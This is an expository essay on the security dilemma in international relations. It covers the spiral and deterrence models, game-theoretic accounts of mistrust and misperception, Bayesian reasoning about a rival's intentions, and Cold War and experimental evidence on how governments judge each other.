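Jervis illustrated the security seeker's problem with Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters eat best if all of them hunt the stag, but each may leave to chase a rabbit if he doubts the others. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, make the problem exact. Two states choose at the same time between restraint and hostility. For a peaceful state:

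- mutual restraint pays 1;
- exploiting a restrained rival pays *g*, which is less than 1;
- being exploited pays −*l*, a loss;
- mutual hostility pays 0.

There is also a probability *m* that the rival is a hostile type, which chooses hostility whatever the other side does. If a peaceful rival would show restraint, then restraint is worth (1 − *m*) − *ml* on average, and hostility is worth (1 − *m*)*g*. Restraint is therefore worthwhile only when

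*m* ≤ (1 − *g*) / (1 − *g* + *l*)

With *l* at 1 and *g* at 0.5, a peaceful state can tolerate up to a one-in-three chance that its rival is hostile. Raising *g* to 0.8 cuts that limit to one in six. A government that is 80 percent sure of its rival's good intentions would then be right to arm against it, even though it would still prefer mutual restraint. Van Evera calls this kind of conflict a tragedy.

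An offensive advantage raises both *g* and *l*, and *l* also depends on how vulnerable a state is. With *g* at 0.5, a state that would lose only 0.25 by being exploited can tolerate suspicion of up to two in three, while one that would lose 4 can tolerate only one in nine. In Jervis's example, Europe after the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was safe on its island and could wait for a troublemaker to reveal itself, but Austria had strong neighbors on every side and wanted to intervene at the first sign of unrest. Jervis also suggested breaking a large bargain into small steps, so that neither side risks much at any one step.

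Low suspicion makes peace possible but does not guarantee it. If each state expects even a peaceful rival to be hostile, hostility is the best reply and the expectation proves correct. Peace also requires trust on both sides. The published chapter *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) considers a state that everyone knows to be peaceful but that distrusts its rival. The state arms out of fear, and the rival foresees this and arms as well, despite knowing that the state is peaceful.

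Taking turns can help because, if the second state sees the first state's move before answering, a hostile opening brings a hostile reply and the gain from exploitation disappears. With *l* at 1 and no misreading, the state that moves first can tolerate suspicion of up to one in two, however large *g* is. If the second state sometimes mistakes restraint for hostility, this limit falls. With *g* at 0.8, taking turns stops being an advantage once such mistakes happen 40 percent of the time.

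### Why an arms buildup raises suspicion

In this game the level of suspicion is given from the start, whereas in a spiral it rises. Glaser found a gap in Jervis's account of that rise. Jervis had written that states tend to assume the worst when they cannot infer a rival's motives from its weapons. But if security seekers and expansionist states buy the same weapons, a purchase reveals nothing about the buyer's motives, and a rational government has no reason to change its mind about them.

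Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, filled the gap by assuming that a government is unsure how frightened its rival is, as well as what the rival wants. Suppose the government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the rival is expansionist, a 40 percent chance that it is a frightened security seeker, and a 40 percent chance that it is a security seeker that feels safe. If only a security seeker that feels safe would refrain from arming, a buildup rules out that possibility, and the chance that the rival is expansionist rises from 20 to 33 percent. The government has reasoned correctly, but if the rival was only frightened, the government has become more suspicious of a harmless state.

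The psychological errors that Jervis described can make a spiral worse, but Kydd's result means that one can occur without them. Evidence that officials reasoned carefully therefore does not count against the spiral model. Kydd also found that weak states, and states for which arms races and war are especially costly, are the most likely to hold back to show that they mean no harm, which is an example of a costly signal.

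### How common are spirals between security seekers?

Acemoglu and Wolitzky quote Kydd's conclusion, from a 2005 book, that spirals between security seekers are "likely to be a small proportion of observed conflicts", especially as information improves. In his models, evidence about a rival is right more often than it is wrong, so two peaceful states usually come to trust each other. Most of the remaining conflicts therefore involve at least one state that really is aggressive. If Kydd is right, an analyst who knows only that two states are bitter rivals should assume that the spiral model probably doesn't explain their rivalry.

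In one version of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's game, two states meet repeatedly and take turns moving first. A state always recognizes hostility but occasionally misreads restraint as hostility. If both sides know when this has happened, the misread state understands why its rival has turned hostile and keeps showing restraint until the rival reads it correctly. Two peaceful states are therefore certain to reach lasting peace eventually.

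A state usually cannot know how its rival has interpreted its actions, such as whether the rival sees its military budget as normal or as a provocation. Suppose *l* is 1, *g* is 0.8, each side begins with a suspicion of 20 percent, and one restrained act in twenty is misread. By Acemoglu and Wolitzky's formulas, a single misreading in the first round raises the second state's suspicion to 83 percent, and that state turns hostile. The first state sees the hostility but not the mistake behind it, so its own suspicion rises to 72 percent. Neither state will risk restraint when its suspicion is above 47 percent, so they remain enemies permanently, although both are peaceful.

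Their direct reply to Kydd also assumes that each state remembers only its rival's latest move. Conflict then comes in cycles instead of being permanent. After enough rounds, a state realizes that a misreading has probably occurred at some point, so hostility no longer reveals much about its rival, and it tries restraint again. With the same numbers, two peaceful states make a fresh start every seven rounds and spend about 18 percent of rounds in conflict. If misreadings are one-fifth as common, fresh starts come every thirty rounds, and the time in conflict falls only to 14 percent. However rare misreadings become, the time in conflict stays above 13 percent, because states find a false alarm more convincing when false alarms are rare.

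This refutes the idea that better information must make tragic conflicts disappear, but it does not make them the usual kind of conflict. If each state has a 20 percent chance of being hostile and misreadings are extremely rare, just under a fifth of the rounds spent in conflict are between two peaceful states. If *l*, the loss from being exploited, is 3 instead of 1, the share is about 45 percent. The frequency of tragic spirals therefore depends heavily on the size of this loss, which is one of the things Jervis's offense-defense balance was meant to capture.

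The assumption of short memory suits some conflicts better than others. Acemoglu and Wolitzky apply it to Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought repeated civil wars from 1851 on, separated by years of peace, and where hard-line leaders negotiated the power-sharing agreement of 1957. Foreign ministries keep files that cover much more than a rival's last move. But those files record what their own officials saw, so two governments with good records can still disagree about who started a quarrel.

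A more serious limitation is that the states in this model care only about the current round. None of them shows restraint to change what its rival will believe later, so the model leaves out deliberate reassurance. Kydd had studied reassurance in a two-round game and found that peaceful states can sometimes establish trust even when they begin too suspicious to cooperate in a single round.

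## How could an analyst tell which model fits?

In Kydd's games and those of Acemoglu and Wolitzky, each state knows how likely a peaceful rival and a hostile one are to arm or hold back. A real government must estimate these likelihoods, and it usually sees only actions that either kind of rival might take. Jervis wrote in 2001 that the same hostile action can come from hope of gain or fear of loss, so behavior alone is rarely enough to identify a security dilemma, and he therefore recommended that scholars consult archives. If behavior were enough, he reasoned, governments would presumably notice when they were in a security dilemma and try to cope with it.

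### What the archives would have to contain

If the Cold War was a security dilemma, the records should contain evidence that leaders:

- deeply feared, on one side or both, that the other was aggressive or would become so;
- saw their own conduct as protecting the status quo;
- regretted the strife and were looking for ways to reduce it, or were at least open to them;
- would have welcomed measures to stabilize the status quo.

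Jervis also asks why disputes went unsettled. Two states in a security dilemma may have real disagreements, but the main obstacle to resolving them should be each side's fear that the other will exploit it. If the Cold War was a security dilemma, much of the conflict would have disappeared had each government been able to read the other's files.

The security dilemma requires a fear of aggression, which a state would feel even if it wanted nothing from its neighbors. Soviet leaders worried that the West would block their moves, but an expansionist government has that worry too. Leaders on both sides also dreaded nuclear war, but this often made them more careful. A memorandum that merely calls the other side dangerous could reflect any of these fears.

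Officials may also describe ambitions as security needs. Historians have changed their minds about whether French demands for security after the First World War were unreasonable. Those who find such demands unreasonable must decide whether the leaders sincerely believed in them or used them as cover. Even the leaders may not know. Glaser suggests that a government that is bad at evaluating its policies can justify greedy actions as self-protection and come to believe the justification. It may also fail to see that its expansion provoked the alliances it now fears. An analyst reading its files would find sincere fear, even though the government's ambition had produced the danger.

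Soviet assessments of the Western threat are often too vague to settle which model fits. Soviet documents also cannot refute the charge that the United States was expansionist, because that charge concerns American motives. Jervis thinks even complete records might not establish what a government would have done if its rival had acted differently.

Some explanations are also more comfortable than others. Jervis calls the security dilemma a "no fault" argument, and thinks it could have helped the United States and the Soviet Union reconcile if the latter had survived the end of the Cold War. Few American scholars argue that both superpowers were expansionist. This is logically possible, and historians often describe the great powers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries that way, but people dislike accounts with no sympathetic main actor.

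### Evidence available at the time

Because governments cannot wait for archives to open, the table lists evidence they could look for during a rivalry, whether or not officials relied on it.

| Evidence | Expected from a security seeker | Expected from an expansionist state | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to concessions | Reciprocates genuine ones | Demands more | Fear of a trick; cooperation meant to buy time |
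| Response to firmness | Becomes more hostile | Backs down if it believes the threat | Weakness may force a security seeker to yield; strength may let any state ignore a challenge |
| Chances to expand | Passes up gains it does not need for safety | Takes them | Fear of resistance; gains that carry no risk |
| Force posture | Prefers forces suited to defense | Builds forces suited to attack | Alliance commitments; plans to counterattack; military influence |
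| Costly signals | Sends them if it can afford the risk | Rarely sends them | A frightened state may not dare to |

In *Untangling the Cold War* (1971), the sociologists Gamson and Modigliani tried to infer each side's aims from its responses to the other. Using *New York Times* reports on the Cold War from 1946 to 1963, coders classified each reported action as conciliatory, neutral or refractory (uncooperative). They measured its importance by the story's place on the front page and the size of the headline, then combined the classification and importance into a score running from belligerent to accommodative. Gamson and Modigliani compared the record with what competing theories implied, including those that blamed Soviet expansion and those that blamed the United States.

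They concluded that both coalitions mainly wanted to keep what they had, and that both were equally responsible for the Cold War. Each saw the other as an opportunist trying to expand, and each wrongly believed that its own limited aims were clear to the other. These mistakes are close to the two errors that the spiral model describes.

Jan Triska, reviewing *Untangling the Cold War* for *Slavic Review*, objected that a study of interaction cannot rely on one side's newspaper. Gamson and Modigliani had reported a high correlation between the *Times* and translated articles from the Soviet papers *Pravda* and *Izvestiia*. The correlation did not persuade Triska, although he was fairly certain that Soviet data would confirm their conclusions. The method also assumes that governments are responding to each other. Robert Slusser and Harry Gelman explained Soviet policy as a product of power struggles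 within the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling body. If they were right, some Soviet moves that followed Western ones were not responses to the West.

A state's response may also depend more on its power than on its motives. Lebovic (2003), in *The Limits of Reciprocity*, found that the United States accommodated hostile Soviet acts over long periods while the Soviets were less accommodating. This generally supports the view that a dominant state can safely ignore minor challenges. An analyst should therefore be cautious about treating a mild American response as evidence of good intentions, or a harsher Soviet one as evidence of bad intentions.

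Concessions are just as hard to use as a test. A security-seeking state may be ready to reciprocate a genuine concession but suspect that a friendly gesture is meant to make it lower its guard, or worry that its own reasonableness will look like weakness. Its first reply could then resemble an expansionist state's. In 1946 Maxim Litvinov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, privately told the CBS correspondent Richard Hottelet that Western concessions would lead only to further demands. Litvinov's forecast fits the deterrence model, but it was one official's opinion.

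Even a rival's clear response to a threat doesn't show how it would have responded to a concession, or vice versa. The MIT OpenCourseWare course note points out that threats and inducements both work with some rivals, and neither works with others. If a concession improves a rival's behavior, a threat might have improved it too. An analyst would need to see both policies tried under similar conditions, which governments rarely do.

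### Restraint, weapons and costly signals

The chances to expand that a rival passes up deserve more attention, but observers tend to overlook them because nothing happens, and they are hard to count. According to Jervis, Stalin left some opportunities unused, most obviously in Greece. But Stalin held back mainly where he expected a strong Western response, and an expansionist state would have held back there too.

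Most states will take easy, safe gains, so an analyst learns more when a rival refuses a safe gain or runs a serious risk for one it does not need. The analyst has to judge the risk as the rival saw it, which is easy to get wrong from outside, as Western governments probably did in Korea in 1950.

The Soviet army's posture in Europe was good evidence of what the army could do, but it misled Western governments about what Soviet leaders wanted. The conventional force there was very large and configured for attack, so Western leaders had to assume the worst. Yet Jervis sees no reason to believe that Soviet leaders seriously contemplated an unprovoked, all-out attack, at least after 1950. They needed a large army to control Eastern Europe. Its offensive posture lasted because few civilian leaders knew much about it, and because Brezhnev and his immediate successors avoided challenging the military.

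A Soviet analyst would have had similar trouble interpreting Western plans. Glaser notes that some strategists wanted NATO to have an offensive conventional strategy because they thought the ability to defeat a Soviet invasion would not be enough to deter one. He distinguishes offensive forces that a state needs for its own defense from those it doesn't need. The unneeded forces are more likely to make a rival suspect bad intentions, but they too can have an innocent explanation. A government may want them as a bargaining chip in arms talks or buy them because of domestic politics.

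Two governments may also disagree about how much military force is necessary. In *Fear Factor* (Foreign Affairs, 2024), Glaser gives the example of the Obama administration moving more American forces to East Asia as Chinese military power grew. China believed the forces already there were sufficient for their stated purposes, so it interpreted the additional ones as a sign of hostility.

Promises of peace reveal little, since an expansionist state also has reason to make them. A costly signal is an act that a state with the opposite intentions would find too expensive or risky to imitate. A lavish summit is a poor signal because it costs a peaceful government as much as an aggressive one. Giving up forces suited to attack is more informative because an expansionist state would lose the means to carry out its plans, while a security-seeking state might lose little that it needed. A leader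 can also send a costly signal by taking the political risk of overriding the military or another powerful group at home. Gorbachev's arms cuts are the best-known candidates for costly signals during the Cold War.

Such signals are hardest to send when they would be most useful. A frightened state that cuts its forces may make itself less secure if its rival really is aggressive. A state also needs to signal that it will defend itself, and the two signals can interfere with each other. For example, the United States committed itself to defending exposed West Berlin partly to make its threats believable in a nuclear age. In principle, Jervis writes, a state could show such resolve without infringing on its rival's interests, but in practice this was very difficult.

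### How much should one act change a judgment?

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence. An analyst using it can compare how often an expansionist state would do what the rival has just done with how often a security seeker would. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that its rival is expansionist, and then the rival enlarges its army. The government would expect this from 95 percent of expansionists and from 80 percent of security seekers, since most frightened states arm too. The new probability that the rival is expansionist is

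(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54

The government has learned very little. A deep unilateral cut is much more informative if only 3 percent of expansionists and 30 percent of security seekers would make one. Each row of the table assumes that the two types are equally likely at the start.

| What the rival does | Share of expansionists that would do it | Share of security seekers that would do it | New probability of expansionism |
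|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarges its army | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Does not enlarge its army | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Makes a deep unilateral cut | 3% | 30% | 9% |
| Makes no such cut | 97% | 70% | 58% |

The two most common observations, a buildup and the absence of a deep cut, barely change the estimate. Most security seekers in this example never make a deep cut, so a government that waits for one will remain suspicious of many harmless rivals.

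An analyst can also become overconfident by counting repeated evidence as independent. A government that was frightened last year is probably still frightened this year, so later buildups add little new evidence. Treating ten annual buildups as independent would raise the analyst's estimate of the probability of expansionism from 50 to 85 percent.

Observers' initial beliefs also matter. Suppose two officials put the chance that a rival is expansionist at 80 and 20 percent. After a buildup, their estimates rise only to 83 and 23 percent, so the officials still disagree widely. After a deep cut, the estimates fall to 29 and 2 percent, and both officials now think the rival is probably a security seeker.

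Their estimates converge only if they agree that an expansionist state would rarely make such a cut. If the more suspicious official thought that 15 percent of expansionists would make it as a trick, that official's estimate would fall only from 80 to 67 percent. Officials who disagree about whether a signal is sincere often disagree about how much a state would give up by faking it.

### How sure does a government need to be?

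Glaser argues in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that states should not assume the worst when they are uncertain, because this can make their policies too provocative. A government needs to estimate how likely its rival is to be expansionist and, separately, how much harm a misjudgment would do.

Let *p* be the probability that the rival is expansionist. Let *E* be the cost of reassuring an expansionist state and *S* the cost of being firm with a security seeker, and suppose that the right policy costs nothing in either case. Firmness then has the lower expected cost when *pE* is greater than (1 − *p*)*S*, or

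*p* > *S* / (*S* + *E*)

If wrongly reassuring an expansionist and being needlessly firm would be equally harmful, the government should choose firmness once the probability of expansionism passes 50 percent. A single buildup raises it to 54 percent, which is just enough. If wrongly reassuring an expansionist would be nine times as harmful, the threshold falls to 10 percent. The deep cut lowers the probability to 9 percent, which then only just justifies reassurance. But if needless firmness would be four times as harmful as wrongly reassuring an expansionist, perhaps because a spiral could end in nuclear war over a minor dispute, the government should be more than 80 percent sure of expansionism before choosing firmness.

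Two officials can therefore agree about a rival's intentions and still want opposite policies. This qualifies Jervis's earlier conclusion that the deterrence and spiral camps disagreed mainly about the Soviet Union, since they could also have disagreed about how bad each mistake would be. Richard Perle, for example, argued for arming when in doubt and treated needless firmness as little more than wasted money, which makes *S* very small.

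A government can sometimes reduce its uncertainty with a limited gesture before committing to either policy. Suppose the rival is equally likely to be a security seeker or an expansionist, *E* is 60 and *S* is 40. Without more evidence, firmness is the better choice, with an expected loss of 20. Suppose also that 60 percent of security seekers would reciprocate a small gesture, but only 10 percent of expansionists would. If the government offers reassurance when the rival reciprocates and stands firm when it does not, its expected loss falls to 11. The gesture is worth trying if the loss from making it is less than 9.

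This advantage disappears once 40 percent of expansionists would reciprocate the gesture to hide their aims, because even a friendly reply would then not make reassurance the better choice. A useful test therefore requires something in return that an expansionist state would be reluctant to give.

### What the concession gives away

The harm from a mistaken concession depends partly on what the government concedes and to whom. In the MIT OpenCourseWare course note, Van Evera lists four conditions that help an analyst judge when firmness or conciliation is safer.

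An analyst can first ask whether the rival has large aims beyond those it declares. Under the deterrence model, an aggressor knows that it is one, but Van Evera thinks some aggressors do not see themselves that way. He calls them "neurotic Wilhelmine states", after the Germany of Wilhelm II, and says they forget each act of aggression once it is over. Conciliation may be safer with these states, because threats will seem unprovoked to them. Firmness is safest with an aggressor that knows it is one, because it is only testing whether others have recognized its aims.

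The legitimacy of the rival's claim matters because giving in to an illegitimate one sets a wider precedent. The Rhineland, for instance, was German territory when German troops returned in 1936, so accepting their return implied less about future claims than accepting them in a neighboring country would have. The rival's own view of its claim also matters, because refusing a bad claim that it sincerely believes in may be more dangerous than the claim's merits suggest.

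Van Evera also considers the rival's strength. A strong state is more likely to conclude that its threats produced the concession, whereas a weak state is more likely to think it won the concession because its claim was just. This makes concessions to strong states riskier, although a government also has the most reason to avoid fighting strong states.

The last condition is whether the concession adds to the rival's power. If it does, the concession is dangerous even if the rival wants only security today, because the rival may widen its aims once it can take more. The Sudetenland contained Czechoslovakia's border fortifications, so giving it to Germany in 1938 made the rest of the country easier to seize.

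A government can estimate the last two conditions without knowing what the rival's leaders want, which makes them useful when evidence about motives is weak. But the conditions may conflict. A strong rival could have a legitimate claim to a valuable province, and the note gives no rule for weighing the danger of refusing the claim against the danger of accepting it.

### Rivals that fit neither model

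Greed and insecurity are both matters of degree, and Glaser faulted both models for leaving out states with a good deal of each, which he calls "mixed" in Foreign Affairs. A mixed state would be prone to aggression even if it were certain that its adversary wanted only security, and insecurity makes aggression more likely.

A state can be both insecure and greedy, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. Its files would show real fear, and it might behave somewhat better after reassurance, but it would also pursue gains it did not need for safety. An analyst who assumed that a state must be one or the other could find some evidence for either view. If the analyst settled on greed, they would see every threatening act as confirmation and overlook the state's insecurity.

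Glaser suggests that Russia may be an example. On this reading, Russia had ambitions in Ukraine before NATO moved toward admitting the country, and the prospect of admission made Russia insecure and more likely to act on them. Abandoning expansion might have delayed an invasion but would not have removed the ambitions, while admitting Ukraine would have made Russia less secure. Glaser thinks the slow process NATO chose may have been the worst option, because it alarmed Russia without protecting Ukraine. Others reject this explanation and attribute Russia's behavior either to expansionism alone or to a reaction to NATO.

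For a mixed rival, the usual compromise is to keep a strong deterrent while avoiding forces and policies that threaten the rival unnecessarily. Glaser observes that a government unsure which model applies may choose much the same policy. This policy can therefore be reasonable even before the analyst knows what kind of state the rival is.

The compromise fails when the two sides disagree about what the status quo should be. China regards unification with Taiwan as a matter of security and territorial integrity, while the United States rejects the use of force to achieve it. Because the two governments disagree about both the status quo and acceptable ways to settle the dispute, Glaser does not consider the dispute, strictly speaking, a security dilemma, though he adds that security-dilemma dynamics still make it worse. Even purely defensive weapons on the island could alarm China, because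 they might make Taiwan more willing to declare independence and harder for China to coerce or invade.

The two models can also describe different stages of one conflict. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare discuss a state that thinks its rival is a coward, perhaps because the rival has appeased it, and starts to bully it. The rival then resists, and a spiral can begin. The spiral may be slow or fail to develop, however, because the bully knows it is doing harm and the resistance shows that the rival is not a coward.

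### When understanding is not enough

Jervis uses the term "deep security dilemma" for a conflict in which both sides might give up expansion in exchange for security, but no available arrangement could make both feel secure. In the simplest case, each side needs a larger army than the other to feel safe, so no pair of armies could satisfy both, even if they sincerely agreed that mutual security would be better than competition.

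Jervis mentions other causes, including new technology, events that neither side controls, and fear that the other's relative power is growing dangerously. Beliefs about what security requires can have the same effect. A minister to Catherine the Great argued that "that which stops growing begins to rot". A government that believes this has to compete even if safety is its main goal. Henry Kissinger similarly argued that revolutionary governments were disruptive mainly because they were too insecure to be reassured.

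The archives of two states in a deep security dilemma might contain the fear and regret that Jervis's criteria require. But unlike in an ordinary security dilemma, opening the files would not end the conflict, because mistrust was not the main obstacle. A historian can look for missed opportunities to radically improve relations in an ordinary dilemma, but there are none in a deep one unless something changes the technology, the balance of power or what the two governments think they need.

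The answer can also depend on which part of a government's reasoning an analyst examines. If Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba to pressure Western positions in West Berlin, they look offensive. But Jervis thinks he wanted that pressure mainly to keep West Germany free of nuclear weapons and to protect Soviet control in the East, which makes the missiles look more defensive.

An analyst who looks only at a rival's immediate aim may mistake a security seeker for an expansionist. But almost any conquest can be traced to some hope of safety, so looking at deeper goals can make every state seem defensive. It is more useful to ask whether the rival would accept another way to reach its deeper goal, one that its opponent could tolerate. If it would, the two sides have something to negotiate about, even if the rival's immediate demand is unacceptable.

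## How did governments judge each other's intentions?

John Foster Dulles, the American Secretary of State from 1953 to 1959, saw the Soviet Union behave in very different ways. Stalin died about six weeks after Dulles took office. Stalin's successors helped end the Korean War, withdrew from Austria in 1955 and denounced Stalin's crimes in 1956, but later that year they crushed an uprising in Hungary. If conduct alone were enough to change an official's view of a rival, these events would have given Dulles several reasons to change his view of the Soviet Union.

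### One official's image of an enemy

In *The belief system and national images*, the political scientist Ole Holsti (1962) used these years to study how events affected officials' views of a rival. He distinguished a belief system, a person's complete view of the world, from an image, one part of that view, such as how the person sees a particular country. Officials act on their images whether or not they are accurate.

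Holsti analyzed Dulles's public statements about the Soviet Union, including speeches, press conferences and testimony to Congress. He divided them into assertions and scored these on four scales: whether Soviet policy was friendly or hostile, whether the Soviet Union was strong or weak, whether its policies were succeeding or failing, and whether it was good or bad overall. He could then see which judgments changed together over time.

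When Dulles saw Soviet policy as less hostile, he also saw the Soviet Union as weaker and less successful, so his low overall opinion of the country hardly changed. In May 1956, for example, Moscow announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. Dulles thought the men were needed in industry, and remarked that he would rather have them standing guard than making atomic bombs.

This way of thinking became known as the "inherent bad faith" model. Those who held it took hostile Soviet acts as confirmation that the Soviet Union was hostile, and friendly acts as a sign that weakness had forced it to behave. Either way, they saw reason for the United States to keep up the pressure, and no Soviet act could count as evidence of peaceful aims.

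Attributing a friendly act to weakness can be reasonable, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an official is 80 percent sure that a rival is expansionist and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it is weak, whether or not it is expansionist. The official expects a friendly gesture from 60 percent of weak expansionists, 5 percent of strong ones, and 60 percent of security seekers, weak or strong. If the rival makes the gesture, then by Bayes' rule the official should raise the probability that it is weak from 20 to 48 percent, but should also lower the probability that it is expansionist from 80 to 52 percent. The probability that it is expansionist would stay at 80 percent only if the official already knew that the rival was weak.

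Dulles had some evidence of Soviet weakness apart from the Soviet Union's friendly acts. Soviet farming was in poor shape, and East German workers had revolted in 1953. But the Soviet Union also tested its first thermonuclear device that year and launched the first satellite in 1957. If Dulles inferred weakness mainly from the friendly acts, he should also have become less sure of Soviet hostility.

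Jervis later warned that historians must separate a leader's true beliefs from those he wants others to think he holds, and this problem limits Holsti's evidence. Dulles was speaking to Congress, allied governments and Moscow, and he had domestic reasons to stress the danger. His view was also less fixed than Holsti's finding suggests. Ullrich, in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*, concludes that Dulles and President Dwight Eisenhower did change their perceptions of the Soviet Union and its ideology, but only in 1956, three years after Stalin's death. Dulles could therefore be persuaded by evidence, but only very slowly.

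Dulles may also have been right about Soviet aims, which Holsti's study did not test. The study is better evidence that the Soviet leaders of the mid-1950s, if they wanted only security, would have found it very hard to convince him of that.

### Leaders and their intelligence agencies

Leaders and intelligence organizations in the same government may judge a rival by different evidence. Keren Yarhi-Milo compared the two groups in her 2014 book *Knowing the Adversary*. Her cases were British judgments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American judgments of the Soviet Union during the Carter administration and Reagan's second term. She used declassified documents, intelligence reports and interviews to trace whether each group thought the rival's aims were expansionist, opportunistic or limited to the status quo, and what evidence it cited when it changed its mind.

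Yarhi-Milo compared several explanations, including whether observers judge a rival's intentions by its military capabilities, its military doctrine, or costly actions such as signing a binding arms agreement. She argued instead that observers pay selective attention. Leaders gave most weight to vivid information, especially their impressions from meeting the other side's leaders, and interpreted it through what they already believed. Intelligence organizations relied mainly on the rival's military capabilities, which they had the staff and expertise to track.

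British policy before the Second World War shows that personal impressions can mislead. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man who could be relied on once he had given his word. Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had reached the opposite view soon after Hitler took power. He expected Germany to rearm as fast as it could to overturn the status quo. But he explained his disagreement with the military departments by saying that prophecy was "largely a matter of insight" and that he knew the Germans better. Jervis considers Vansittart's image of Hitler quite accurate, but finds it unclear whether Vansittart reasoned better or had more evidence than those who disagreed.

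After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter said publicly that the invasion had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more than anything else the Soviets had done while he was in office. Soviet military capabilities had hardly changed that week. Carter's advisers had for years drawn different conclusions from the same Soviet conduct. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, saw a pattern of expansion in Soviet moves in Africa, while Secretary of State Cyrus Vance was more inclined to explain them by local circumstances.

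Carter's reaction fits a pattern that Jervis described. When a rival does something unexpected and unwelcome, leaders usually decide that they misread its motives, although they may instead have misread its situation. Moscow could have invaded Afghanistan to expand, or because it feared losing a friendly government on its border. Dulles, by contrast, attributed welcome Soviet behavior to the Soviet situation. A government that explains a rival's bad conduct by its character and its good conduct by its circumstances will grow more suspicious even if the rival's conduct is mixed.

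Yarhi-Milo's findings complicate both models, which treat a rival as a single observer. In the spiral model, an arms buildup frightens the other side. If she is right, it frightens the intelligence analysts first, and its effect on policy depends on whether the leader listens to them. Analysts might also record a cut in forces while the leader pays little attention to it. And they may remain suspicious of a peaceful government as long as its forces stay large.

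In the deterrence model, concessions make a government look weak, but a face-to-face meeting can also give that impression. In August 1939 Hitler told his generals that his enemies were "little worms" and that he had seen them at Munich. By then Britain was rearming and had promised to defend Poland. Hitler's remark suggests that a vivid impression can survive later evidence of resolve, so a defender may struggle to restore its credibility with new weapons or promises.

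Leaders' reliance on meetings is also a problem for the theory of costly signals, which gives little weight to summits. Chamberlain's misjudgment of Hitler shows the danger of relying on meetings, but a leader may also learn something from a long conversation that a count of tanks would not reveal.

Experiments on costly signals have produced mixed results. Political scientist Kai Quek ran three in which some participants could pay a cost to show resolve. According to the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, the more resolved participants were more likely to pay, but recipients did not give way as the payers expected. Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon found that members of the Israeli parliament did take costly signals as evidence of resolve. How credible they found a signal depended on their general outlook on foreign policy rather than on their political or military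 experience. Both studies concerned willingness to fight, so they are only indirect evidence about signals of peaceful intent.

### The Soviet side

Holsti studied an American, and Yarhi-Milo studied two American administrations and a British government. Historians have much less evidence of how Soviet leaders and intelligence officers judged the West, partly because Western archives are far more open. This gap is a serious problem for the spiral model, because testing it requires evidence about both sides.

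The political scientist James Richter (1992) found that each government saw the other as aggressive and responsive only to strength. Each believed the deterrence model and thought the other was the expansionist state. These beliefs would produce a spiral if both governments wanted only security, but both could also hold them if one was right about the other. Richter's finding therefore helps explain why the confrontation lasted, but it cannot establish that both sides wanted only security.

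Officials may also find the deterrence model easier to believe. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer argue that people's intuitive reaction is to retaliate and stand firm, while careful thought tends to favor diplomacy. They support this with an experiment that put people under time pressure, a survey of thinking styles, an analysis of texts by American foreign policy officials during the Cold War, and a case study of Ronald Reagan. They think the intuition evolved because it helped people deal with threats in the distant past. A quick judgment can still be correct, but officials who make one may not have considered whether the rival is frightened.

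### Does it help to take the rival's perspective?

In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis wrote that one would expect every government to have an office to reconstruct its rival's view of the world, and every policy paper to have a section on how the rival would see each option. He admitted this would not be easy.

In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Quek tested whether taking a rival's perspective makes people less hostile. They ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States, randomly giving people different versions of a question so that they could attribute differences in the answers to the wording. By surveying both countries, they could check whether both publics made the same error.

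Kertzer and his coauthors found evidence that both publics overlook how their own country's defensive actions look to the other side. The error was especially strong among Chinese respondents. This supports one part of the spiral model.

They also found that taking the rival's perspective changed people's policy preferences, but often toward escalation, which is less encouraging for the model's supporters. According to *Effort versus accuracy* (Landau-Wells 2024), people could escalate or de-escalate in response to the same action, depending on what they already believed about the adversary. Quek's summary on the HKU page adds that perspective-taking can backfire when people see a threat to their identity and goals.

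People may use their existing image of a rival to imagine how it thinks. Someone who believes China is frightened may imagine a government worried about American ships near its coast, and favor restraint. Someone who believes China wants to dominate Asia may imagine a government waiting for the right moment, and favor a buildup. Taking China's perspective would then make each person more confident in the policy their initial belief suggested.

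Don Casler and Dylan Groves also found a conditional effect when they studied whether considering another country's point of view makes Americans more willing to cooperate with it. It did, but as Landau-Wells notes, only among people with certain partisan leanings. The JOP blog's *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* summarizes the study.

People may also guess wrong about what others find threatening. Landau-Wells tested this with 839 Americans and two domestic issues, climate change and illegal immigration. Half of the participants rated how far one of these issues threatened them in nine ways, such as physical harm or financial loss. The others guessed the ratings of people who were concerned about the issue. She counted a guess as accurate if it fell within the range of answers that concerned people had given or plausibly could have given, and compared the results with random guessing.

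Participants who also thought the issue was dangerous did better than chance. Those who did not were right less often than if they had guessed at random, although their wrong guesses were closer to the truth than random ones. Landau-Wells takes this as a sign that they were trying but had the wrong idea of what worried people were like. Sharing the belief that the issue was dangerous mattered more than sharing a party or an ideology. Asking participants to think about the worried people's emotions first did not significantly improve their accuracy.

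The task in Landau-Wells's study was much easier than judging a foreign government, because nobody was trying to deceive anyone and everyone lived in the same country. Yet it resembles the security dilemma in an important way, because a government that sees its own forces as harmless has to explain why another government finds them frightening. Dean Acheson was in that position when China entered the Korean War. If the study's result carries over to foreign policy, Acheson might have thought hard about China's view and still misjudged it.

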